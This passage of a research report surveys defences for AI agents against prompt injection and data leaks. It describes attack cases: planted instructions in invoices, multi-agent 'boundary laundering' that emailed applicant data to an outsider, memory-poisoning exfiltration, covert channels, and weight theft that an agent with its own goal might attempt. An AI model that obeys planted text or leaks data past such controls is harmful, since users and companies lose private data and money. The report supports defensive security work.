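The team reached its count of zero successful attacks partly by reviewing the results by hand. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues give three reasons for such discrepancies: AgentDojo sometimes counted a tool call that the policy had blocked, some of the attackers' goals were harmless actions that the policy allowed, and some only changed the wording of a reply, for example to recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES is not meant to prevent changes of wording, but a user who followed the recommendation might still consider the attack successful.

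The labels were also unusually well suited to the test. AgentDojo does not come with labels, so the team marked a type of field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Every attack therefore began in a field already marked as untrusted, whereas a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

In these tests FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, so the results provide little evidence about whether hidden variables help with accidental leaks like the reply to Marco. The tests also left out constrained decoding, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it, so the method for the meeting request is sound in theory but was not tested here.

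Some of the completed tasks were lucky guesses. The team also tested an agent that could pass variables to tools but never read them. With GPT-4o and checks, it still completed 46% of tasks. In some travel tasks, it picked the right hotel without seeing any ratings. With o1, it completed only about 20% of tasks.

### Results from other teams and newer models

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), from another team, provides a partial comparison by applying FIDES's label policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 33% of tasks, which is nearer to Costa and colleagues' result for an ordinary agent with checks than to their result for FIDES. A policy based only on where each argument came from, rather than on everything the agent had read, allowed it to complete 63%. This policy is somewhat riskier, because an agent that has read planted instructions may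 still act if the arguments it uses have acceptable sources.

Reports differ on how many of AgentDojo's tasks CaMeL completes. Tallam and Miller report 67%. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 tasks, the model wrote a plan that was permitted but did not do what the user wanted, so a stronger planner would probably have completed more.

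AgentDojo is now less useful for measuring security because recent models resist its attacks without added protection. In a version of the benchmark for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none of the 949 attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.5, while 36% succeeded against GPT-4.1. *APPA* (2026), which studies an information-flow design that lets agents recover from blocked steps, left out AgentDojo for this reason. On another benchmark, it recorded no successful attacks in 720 attempts against three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and the agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks.

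A model that resists the attacks in an old benchmark can still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that delegate work, cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model followed some planted instructions, and the attacks' success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. An attacker who can send a thousand emails needs only one to work, so there is still a case for protection that does not depend on the model's judgement.

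That protection is limited to what its rules cover. The same study tested its rules on AgentDojo, assuming that the attacker already controlled the model's tool calls. Eighteen attacks still succeeded, four of them because the policy did not cover a particular combination of actions.

### Agents that remember

CaMeL and FIDES protect an agent during a single task, but many assistants keep information for later tasks. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent shows the stored invoice to its planning model, an instruction planted in the invoice can take effect then. Even if the planning model never sees the invoice, the agent may still send the money to the attacker's account.

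SPA, their design, calls the planning model once for each request. The model writes a complete plan from six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, displaying something to the user, choosing between branches, and repeating steps for each item in a list. Software checks the labels through the whole plan before any step runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the request fails, and the planning model cannot revise the plan.

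SPA splits each stored result into its contents, its label and a description. On Tuesday the planning model receives only the description, for example that the item is an invoice found in response to Monday's request. The planning model wrote that description before the agent fetched the invoice, so the description contains none of the attacker's text. When the plan retrieves the invoice, the software restores its original label, so a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects the account number.

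SPA also covers implicit flows, which FIDES does not. Every step inside a branch takes on the label of the branch's condition. SPA would therefore reject a plan that fetches exchange rates only when Priya's figures show a fall, unless the exchange-rate service had clearance for those figures.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. On the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, planning in advance was almost enough by itself. With the label checks off, attacks succeeded in only four of 949 runs, all involving the same banking task. Turning the checks on stopped those four attacks, but the share of tasks completed without attacks fell from 53% to 29% because the software rejected about half of the plans.

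That is a lot to give up to stop four attacks, although the benchmark probably understates the benefit. Its attacks mostly plant instructions, which SPA's planning model never sees, and few of them quietly change a value such as an account number. Part of the loss also arises because SPA applies one requirement to all of a tool's arguments, so an untrusted message text can block an email to a trusted recipient. FIDES can treat the text and the recipient separately, and Girrens and Wang suggest adding this to SPA.

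To test memory, they split each AgentDojo task into two to five requests. SPA completed 63% of these longer tasks without checks and 35% with them. When a later request needed a result the agent had stored, the plan retrieved it 95% of the time without checks and 90% with them, so descriptions are usually enough for the planning model to find what it needs. With the checks on, AgentDojo recorded successful attacks in 0.2% of runs, though SPA had rejected the plan in two of those runs.

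In another version of the test, the planning model could read the stored contents. Task completion without checks rose from 63% to 66%, and successful attacks rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. Hiding the contents therefore reduces completion only slightly, but the test doesn't show how much it helps prevent attacks, because few of the planted instructions were written to take effect later.

A malicious tool can also attack through its description, which planning models normally read. SPA has an optional mode that hides these descriptions. The planning model makes up the tools its plan needs, and software then looks for real ones that match. About three-quarters of requests failed at the matching stage, and only 14% of tasks succeeded even without label checks. For now, reviewing the descriptions of the tools it installs is more practical for a company.

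### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies as the program runs, so it may discover a problem after the agent has already sent three emails and changed a file. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to examine the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It has four steps:

1. Software converts the program into a map of the states it could pass through, including both sides of every branch.
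2. It marks which tool each state calls and whether the arguments could come from untrusted text.
3. A model checker, a program that searches all the possible paths, tests them against the company's rules.
4. If a path breaks a rule, the checker describes that path, and the planning model rewrites the plan.

In the plan to email Bob, the checker would find that the recipient comes from the quarantined model and report how that value reaches the third line. The planning model could then try another way to get the address. Giving this feedback now is safer than giving it halfway through a task, because no tool has run yet and the description of the faulty path contains no text from the channel.

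Checking the whole plan also allows rules about the order and completion of actions. In an example from a security team, the agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and it must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans that each broke one of these rules. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL cannot express them, so the result illustrates how the systems differ but does not measure how often the difference matters.

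Advance checks are weaker for outbound data. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of the 28 policies on trusted sources that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo, but it generally cannot check who may read a piece of data. That often depends on facts that emerge only during the task, such as who has access to a shared file. For example, a plan to send "the latest email about sales" to Marco looks harmless until the agent finds that the email is Priya's preview. CaMeLoT therefore leaves read-permission checks to CaMeL.

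On AgentDojo's tasks without attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT made the same decision in 59 of the 75 cases where at least one of them completed or blocked the task. Many of the disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked something based on information that was not available before the plan ran. When both would block a plan, CaMeLoT does so before the agent has spent money or changed anything.

### Teams of agents

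Companies often divide work between a coordinating agent and several specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the team. They built a system with a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the details to an outside address.

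The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans, because neither planning model saw the contents of the database. But when the coordinator asked the notification agent to send the summary to Julie, it included the summary's text in the request. The notification agent treated the entire message as a request from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

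The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that if users can ask for ordinary combinations of actions, then in any team of two or more agents that reads from an untrusted source, some request will expose a planning model to untrusted text.

In their remedy, multi-CaMeL, each request between agents consists of an instruction, such as "send the attached text to the named person", and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. The variables keep their capabilities when they move between agents.

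To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individually protected agents used boundary laundering. The average improvement from 0.2% to zero is small, but the benchmark's attacks did not target this weakness. An attacker who knew how the agents passed messages could target it.

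On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. This is some of the best evidence that planning in advance reduces task completion less as models improve. However, the researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on sources or readers, so the figures don't account for legitimate requests that such policies would block.

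Multi-CaMeL also assumes that each agent takes requests from only one other agent. Agents that talk as equals or write to a shared memory have no single point where software can separate instructions from data. The researchers leave those arrangements to future work.

### Tasks that resist planning in advance

All of these designs work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see data before it can choose its next action. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks required this, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in Slack. Results from an office assistant may therefore be weak evidence about how well a design works for an agent that handles payments.

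A yes-or-no question or a short menu makes some of these tasks possible. Neither helps when the untrusted text contains the task itself, as when a user asks the agent to complete whatever is due today in a to-do app, or to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file. The agent has to follow the text, and a label cannot distinguish a genuine bill from one an attacker has altered, so someone has to confirm the source or approve the payment.

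Other tasks fail because the result of one step reveals the need for another that the plan doesn't include. An ordinary agent that finds an empty folder can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for an empty folder. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failed tasks in their tests to plans that the model had fixed too early. In several cases, an agent asked a specialist for data from one period, received data from a nearby period instead, and continued without adjusting for the difference.

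The planning model also has to know what a tool's output will look like, because it writes the code that handles the output before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL performed reasonably. A company can describe each tool's output format once, but it can't describe the format of web pages it has never seen.

Open-ended research probably fits this design worst, because each page determines what to search for next. For such work, removing another of the three conditions for a leak is often easier. An agent with no access to private data can read the web freely and choose its own next step, and a separate agent can treat the first agent's report as untrusted text.

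Alex's original request, to deal with the unanswered emails, falls somewhere in between. The planning model could write a program that has the quarantined model choose from a menu for each email: reply, propose a meeting, or leave it for Alex. Replies would go only to the original sender, and the quarantined model would draft them from documents that the sender is already allowed to read. An attacker could still pick the menu option and influence the wording of the reply, but would receive no information they couldn't already read. Emails that don't fit the menu would wait for Alex, so the more of them there were, the less useful the assistant would be.

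## Where tracking fails and how much can still leak

Even the menu design for Alex's inbox leaks some information. Suppose the assistant checks Alex's calendar before deciding whether to reply, propose a meeting or leave the email for Alex. The sender sees which option the assistant chose and so learns a little about the calendar, even though the assistant copied nothing from it.

Labels and capabilities can miss a flow like this one and can fail in several other ways. An operator who knows the cause of a failure can usually tell whether to correct a label, change the software or bring in a person. If a gap can't be closed completely, the operator can often still limit how much can leak through it.

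### Five causes of failure

#### Influence on which action the agent chooses

FIDES does not track implicit flows such as the calendar leak. In the logs, such a flow looks like a permitted tool call with harmless arguments, so a reviewer has to ask why the agent made the call at all.

CaMeL tries to stop leaks through a program's decisions. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is above a certain amount, the email takes on the balance's label and CaMeL blocks it. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps. First, CaMeL updates labels only for the steps a program runs, although a skipped step can also reveal how a decision went. Second, when a policy blocks a program, code outside the tracked part lets the agent try again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on private data, so repeated attempts can reveal more and more of it.

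Garby and colleagues' remedy is a small programming language, LLMbda, whose rules cover the whole agent, including its retries. The agent tests its program on invented data until it works, and only then runs it on real data. They have a computer-checked proof that private data in this language can affect public results only through whether the program finishes.

#### Meaning that survives rewording

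A label on the whole conversation still applies however much the text is reworded, but it leads to label creep. Some trackers try to be more precise by working out which sources a text draws on, and rewording can make them miss a source. If they miss a confidential one, a message with confidential content goes out under a public label.

DAPLab argues that a tracker which requires zero influence will be either too strict or too slow for language models. It proposes measuring the influence instead. Its method, GIF, estimates how much the model's output would change if the numbers representing an input passage changed slightly. Software can then ignore weak influences and act on strong ones. This reduces label creep, but someone has to decide how weak an influence is safe to ignore.

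#### Data that returns from memory without its label

If the software saves a note without its label, the agent will later read untrusted or confidential text as if it were ordinary. The log of the later session shows the agent acting on its own note, and an investigator with only that log cannot find the original source.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case in ChatGPT's Mac app. Instructions planted in a document or website got into the Memories feature, which stores a user's preferences, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

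*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) reproduced the general problem in two sessions. In the first, an agent read an outside vendor's document and saved a summary of it as a note in the user's name. In the second, it retrieved only that note and tried to send an email. A system that checked who had signed each note allowed the email because the signature was genuine. MemLineage also records which earlier texts each note came from, so it traced the summary back to the vendor's document and blocked the email. In tests with real models, an unprotected GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, although with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as 16%.

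The recorded link to a source can also fade. One version of MemLineage has a model score how strongly each text influenced the next, and it ignores links that do not exceed a threshold. Ouyang and Hou worked out what would happen if the score started at 0.9 and fell by 30% each time the agent summarised its previous summary. At step *k* the score is:

0.9 × 0.7^(*k* − 1)

This gives 0.44 at the third step and 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary loses its link to the outside document and the software treats it as trusted. Ouyang and Hou chose these scores, so they do not measure how fast links weaken in practice. But a threshold that works for one summary may fail for a chain of them. It would be safer to treat a note with no strong link as untrusted.

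Memory tools may also keep copies that the tracker does not know about. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that mem0, an open-source memory tool, has a second, unencrypted database of raw messages. When a user deletes a memory, mem0 writes the old text into that database. Approved messages need tracking too because, as *MNC* (2026) points out, a check before release may not control whether someone later forwards, logs or stores the message.

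#### Wrong labels at the source

Overly permissive labels raise no alerts, so operators have to sample the flows the software allowed and check who could have written or read the data.

Garby and colleagues' mathematically proven guarantee holds only if the developer has labelled every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. They also found that CaMeL's software sometimes dropped the label from untrusted text, so a correct label at the source may not reach the sink. Girrens and Wang note that writing a separate policy for each tool allows finer rules but makes security depend on every policy being correct and complete.

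#### False content in a permitted flow

A label records where data came from, not whether the data is true. Garby and colleagues ran 1,296 attacks against their agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and two succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user had asked, so nobody would notice anything wrong until they compared the payment with the real bill.

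Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences. The CaMeL paper had already identified the same case and excluded it from what the system defends against. A strict rule against acting on the file would stop both the attack and the task. When Garby and colleagues removed the agent's permission to accept untrusted data, the agent using Qwen3.7-plus succeeded in 30 of 48 runs without attacks, down from 36.

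A partial remedy is to take important values from a source that outsiders cannot edit. In six banking tests, Ouyang and Hou's software replaced the attacker's payee and amount with values from a trusted bill. It stopped all six attacks and completed five of the users' tasks, compared with four when it refused the payments instead. However, the trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, so a company would need a reliable equivalent, such as invoice records from its bank.

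Some false content never reaches a tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that checks on actions do nothing about a misleading summary that a person acts on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influenced a decision from evidence that supports it. A false note in memory can cause an action without justifying it, so even a complete record of influences would not show Alex whether the action was right.

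### Tracing flows afterwards with NeuroTaint

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built an auditing tool called NeuroTaint to find three of these kinds of flow: reworded text, influence on the choice of action, and data that returns from memory. It works as follows:

1. While the agent runs, the software records every tool call and memory operation as a point in a graph. Links between the points show which source each piece of data came from.
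2. When the agent saves something to memory, the software saves the source labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves it, even days later.
3. For each sensitive action, the software follows the links back to every untrusted source that could have contributed.
4. It looks for each source's content in the action. It checks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. With long documents, it also compares one passage at a time.
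5. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found" and asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the answer is no, it reports that the source influenced the action.

In one example, a planted search result contains an instruction to send the agent's findings to an outside address. The agent's message contains only the findings, so a text match would not find the planted text in it. Step 5 still detects the flow, because the agent would have had no reason to contact the address without that search result.

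In step 5, the model reads the original history and the altered one, and predicts what the agent would have done. This takes less compute than rerunning the agent, but is less direct.

The team tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built from 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents). Half the scenarios contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. The main score, F1, combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

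F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, for an F1 of 0.928. A baseline modelled on FIDES had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540, for an F1 of 0.522. The table groups the scenarios by type.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow: a small part of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
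| Flow: reworded text | 45 | 37 | 34 |
| Flow: influence on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow: data passed between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flow: a source marked as trusted or not marked at all | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| No flow: ordinary activity | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow: source and action on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow: content the model could already know | 6 | 1 | 3 |

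NeuroTaint rarely raised false alarms about ordinary activity, but it flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the action merely shared a topic. That could be a serious problem in an office where dozens of documents discuss the same project. Shim and colleagues' system may have a similar problem, because its checking model approves a message only if its meaning is unrelated to every protected record.

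### How fair the comparison with FIDES is

Cai and colleagues' baseline differs from the FIDES design that Costa and colleagues published. In the published design, once the agent has read an untrusted page, every later tool call is untrusted too, whether the agent copied the page, reworded it or only let it influence the choice of tool. The baseline instead checks for known paths from a source tool to a sink tool. It missed 15 of the 60 flows of copied text, and the published design should catch those 15 if the sources are labeled correctly.

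The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The team says it gave the baseline the same list of sources and sinks as NeuroTaint, so the most likely cause is a fault in how the baseline connects to those frameworks. Without those four, its F1 would be 0.578, still far below NeuroTaint's 0.927 on the same scenarios.

A program that flagged every scenario would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the baseline's. Labelling the whole conversation would probably come close to flagging everything, since most of the harmless scenarios also include an untrusted source and a sensitive action. So NeuroTaint's main advantage over the published FIDES is likely to be fewer false alarms, and it may well catch fewer real flows within a single session.

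Tracking data through memory is harder to judge. The published design keeps labels on stored data, but this works only if the memory tool saves the labels between sessions. The baseline did not have these labels and caught only five of the 30 flows between sessions or agents.

The team that built NeuroTaint also built the benchmark, and its categories closely match the checks that NeuroTaint performs, which probably favours the tool. Two of the researchers reviewed every scenario template and finalised the labels before comparing the systems, which gives some protection against bias. The labels record what each scenario was designed to do, even if the agent did something else. When the team replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547, partly because the stronger model refused some of the planted instructions. No flow took place in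 the runs where it refused, but the benchmark still counted them as misses.

On two benchmarks from other researchers, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same. Those benchmarks measure whether an agent did something unsafe, so they are a poor test of tracking. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from source to outcome, so a better independent test may not exist yet.

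NeuroTaint would not stop a leak even with perfect scores, because it examines an agent's activity after the email has gone. It is more useful for investigating incidents and finding sources that need stricter labels. The audit adds only about a quarter of a second per run, so a company could apply it to all its agents' activity. A second model can then review the runs it flags. In the team's test, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios and dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also dismissed eight real flows.

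### The confinement problem

Computer scientists were studying leaks of this kind long before language models existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak generally leaves none.

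Lampson divided the routes out into three groups:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and someone else can read, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how much the program slows down a shared computer.

For Alex's assistant, a shared document is a storage channel, an email is a legitimate channel, and the exact timing of the assistant's requests is a covert channel.

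Lampson considered it impractical to forbid a confined program from calling any other program, though that would be the safest rule. A more workable rule is that anything the program calls must be either trusted or confined too. For agents, this means a company has to consider every outside tool and every other agent that its agent can contact. Lampson also required that a confined program remember nothing between calls, which rules out most personal assistants.

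For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance what the program may put into them. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, so that the program could not influence the amount. CaMeL similarly fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data.

Closing covert channels hurts performance the most, because the program may have to run more slowly or do pointless work to hide what it is doing. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option, which is to accept some leakage and limit the amount. Restricting the format of the bill, for instance, could reduce the leak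 through it to "a few bits or tens of bits".

### Setting a leak budget in bits

A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely options. If an agent picks one of *n* options and an outsider sees only which one it picked, the choice carries at most log₂ *n* bits. This limit holds however the agent chooses and whatever the attacker has told it to do.

| What the outsider sees | Possible values | Most it can carry |
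|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Reply, propose a meeting or do nothing | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A date in the next year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| A six-digit number | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| Any 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space | 27¹⁰⁰ | 475 bits |

For several choices in a row, the limits add up:

log₂ *n*₁ + log₂ *n*₂ + … + log₂ *n*ₖ

Ten yes-or-no answers therefore carry at most 10 bits, because there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers.

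Limiting a leak to 10 bits protects long random secrets well but simple facts badly. A leak of *b* bits multiplies an outsider's average chance of guessing a secret in one try by at most 2ᵇ. For a random 128-bit encryption key, 10 bits would raise the chance from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to at most 1 in 2¹¹⁸, which is still far too small for guessing to work. But if a salary is one of 256 possible round figures, 8 bits are enough to identify it exactly, and one bit is enough to reveal whether a company has agreed to a merger.

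Software can enforce a budget like this:

1. For each action, count all the outcomes that the recipient could see, including an error message or no response.
2. Convert the count into bits and add it to a running total for that recipient.
3. If the next action would take the total over the budget, hold it for a person to review.
4. Keep the total when the session ends.

Without step 4, a limit of 10 bits a day would allow 3,650 bits a year. Recipients who might share what they learn also need a joint total.

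Software can count how much could leak only if it knows the possible answers in advance, so the answers have to be constrained. The labels in FIDES record the type of each answer, but combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. The label therefore doesn't show how many answers the agent has already used, and the running total has to be kept separately.

Suppose Alex's assistant works through forty emails and chooses from the three-option menu for each. A sender who sees only the outcome of their own email learns at most 1.6 bits. Someone who could see all forty outcomes would learn at most 63 bits. If the assistant could also choose the order in which it handled the emails, that order could reveal up to 159 more bits, because forty emails have so many possible orders. Handling them in order of arrival prevents this extra leak with no downside.

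Limiting the number of actions helps for the same reason. An agent allowed one request to an outside service can leak much less than an agent allowed a thousand, even if each request looks harmless.

These totals cover only the choice from the menu. If the assistant also writes a free-text reply, a single sentence can leak more information than all forty choices combined. The budget is therefore used together with the rule that the assistant should draft each reply from documents the recipient is already allowed to read.

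### Why timing falls outside the budget

The budget counts what the agent does, but an outsider may also see when the agent acts. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that conveys information through when something happens. If a request could arrive in any second of an hour, its timing alone could carry up to log₂ 3,600 ≈ 11.8 bits, enough for eleven yes-or-no answers. Measuring time more finely would raise this limit, so there is no natural number of options to count.

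A company that needs to protect a very sensitive secret can have separate software hold the agent's messages, pad them all to the same length, and release them at fixed times in a fixed order. An outsider then cannot tell when the agent finished or how much it wrote. This delays the messages, which Alex would probably accept for a nightly report but not for a conversation.

Timing leaks are a low priority for most companies, because an outsider has to observe the timing closely and the agent has to act in a way that links the timing to the secret. Letting an agent write free text to strangers is a much bigger problem and is easier to fix.

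### Volume caps and model weights

For very large secrets, a company can limit how much data leaves. If the cap is *C* gigabytes a day and a secret file is *S* gigabytes, removing the whole file takes at least *S* / *C* days. At 10 GB a day, a 1 TB model file would take at least 100 days. The table applies the same cap to other items, using illustrative sizes.

| Item | Size | Shortest time to leave at 10 GB a day |
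|---|---|---|
| Model file | 1 TB | 100 days |
| Customer database | 50 GB | 5 days |
| Mailbox | 2 GB | 4.8 hours |
| Short report | 1 MB | 9 seconds |
| Password | 16 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |

The cap works equally well against a thief, a hijacked agent and an agent with a goal of its own, because the software does not have to identify the file or the sender's motive. Ordinary traffic slows the theft further by using up part of the allowance. If normal work uses 8 GB a day, only 2 GB is left, and sending the model file would take 500 days unless the thief crowded out legitimate traffic, which people would notice.

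Theft would take less time if a thief could shrink the file or do without part of it, so the company should base its calculation on the smallest version worth stealing. The cap also has to cover all routes out combined, because separate daily caps of 10 GB on five routes allow 50 GB a day.

The most valuable large files at an AI company are its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published with the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, announced limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Security systems can also block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights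 before someone noticed.

In a longer report, Anthropic calls these controls preliminary and experimental, and says it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Neither document gives the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how many days of delay it would add. Anthropic did report that setting the limits helped immediately, because it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

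A cap only delays a leak, so it does little good unless someone looks for unusual traffic during the delay. A 100-day delay is very valuable to a company that reviews such traffic every day. Caps work best on systems that have little need to send data out. A service that answers millions of customers sends so much legitimate text that a cap high enough for normal traffic might also let the weights out. It therefore makes sense to store the weights behind a separate boundary with a much lower limit.

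No practical cap on outgoing data will protect a password, because any connection that can carry a useful message can carry a sixteen-character password. It is safer to keep the password away from the agent, as Anthropic's git proxy does by attaching the credential outside the sandbox. If the agent may have seen a password anyway, the company can replace it so that the old one stops working, which it cannot do with a stolen model.

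## Approving exceptions without wearing out the approver

Flow rules need exceptions, because useful work often involves telling people something new. If Alex asks the assistant to send a client a summary of an internal report, the client learns part of what the report contains. Even a refusal to a stranger reveals that someone dealt with the message. Sabelfeld and Sands give similar examples from ordinary software in *Declassification*. A program may publish the average of a set of secret salaries, and a login page that rejects a password reveals that the guess was wrong.

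Security engineers call a deliberate release of this kind declassification. Limiting the amount of data released is not enough to make declassification safe. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop record up to four digits of a card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, the attacker can learn the whole sixteen-digit number after four purchases. The policy must also specify who controls the release.

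### Releases that an attacker cannot trigger

Declassification is robust if attackers can't affect whether the system releases data or what it releases. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic illustrate this in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* with a one-line program that copies the secret *z* to a public place if *x* is true. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether a release happens, and one who can put a different secret into *z* controls what it contains. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) also requires that attackers cannot influence the timing.

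For an agent, this means a stranger's email must not be able to cause a release or choose its contents. Robustness also simplifies the designer's job, because an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. The designer can therefore check what the system releases when nobody attacks it. But Myers and colleagues caution that robustness does not fully settle whether a release is secure, since a robust system can still release far too much.

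Microsoft's example policy for a chat tool applies the idea by checking both the conversation's integrity and the channel's members.

| Is the conversation trusted? | May every member already read the text? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Send |
| Yes | No | Send |
| No | Yes | Send |
| No | No | Ask a person, and list who would newly see the text |

The second row, like the trusted-action policy, lets the model's own mistakes through. If Alex asks for a project update in a channel that includes Marco and the model adds Priya's sales figures, the software posts them without asking for approval.

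Alex's company could close this gap by checking the readers in every conversation, trusted or not. Alex would then have to confirm each deliberate release too. A compromise is to apply the stricter check only to sensitive material, such as unpublished results.

The fourth row has a different weakness. Planted text cannot release anything by itself, but it can lead the agent to request a release. The outcome then depends on how carefully the approver reads the request.

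### How well people answer

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. The high rate alone does not prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, so they do say no to some kinds of question.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the company's automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

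Anthropic published these results to support its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Even so, a large fall during a session is hard to explain unless repetition makes people less careful.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 303 people, only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

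People can do much better in easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. The prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third described something the assistant should not have done. Bad requests are much rarer in real use, so people have less reason to stay alert.

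### Remembering the answers

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the commercial agents they examined tended either to ask often or to leave decisions to an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. A third option is to ask about each kind of release once and have ordinary software apply the answer from then on. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system called GAAP that does this:

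1. The model writes a plan that refers to private data by name, such as "date of birth", without seeing the value.
2. Software runs the plan and labels each value with the item it came from.
3. Before each tool call, the software works out who would receive each item and looks for a stored permission for that item and that recipient.
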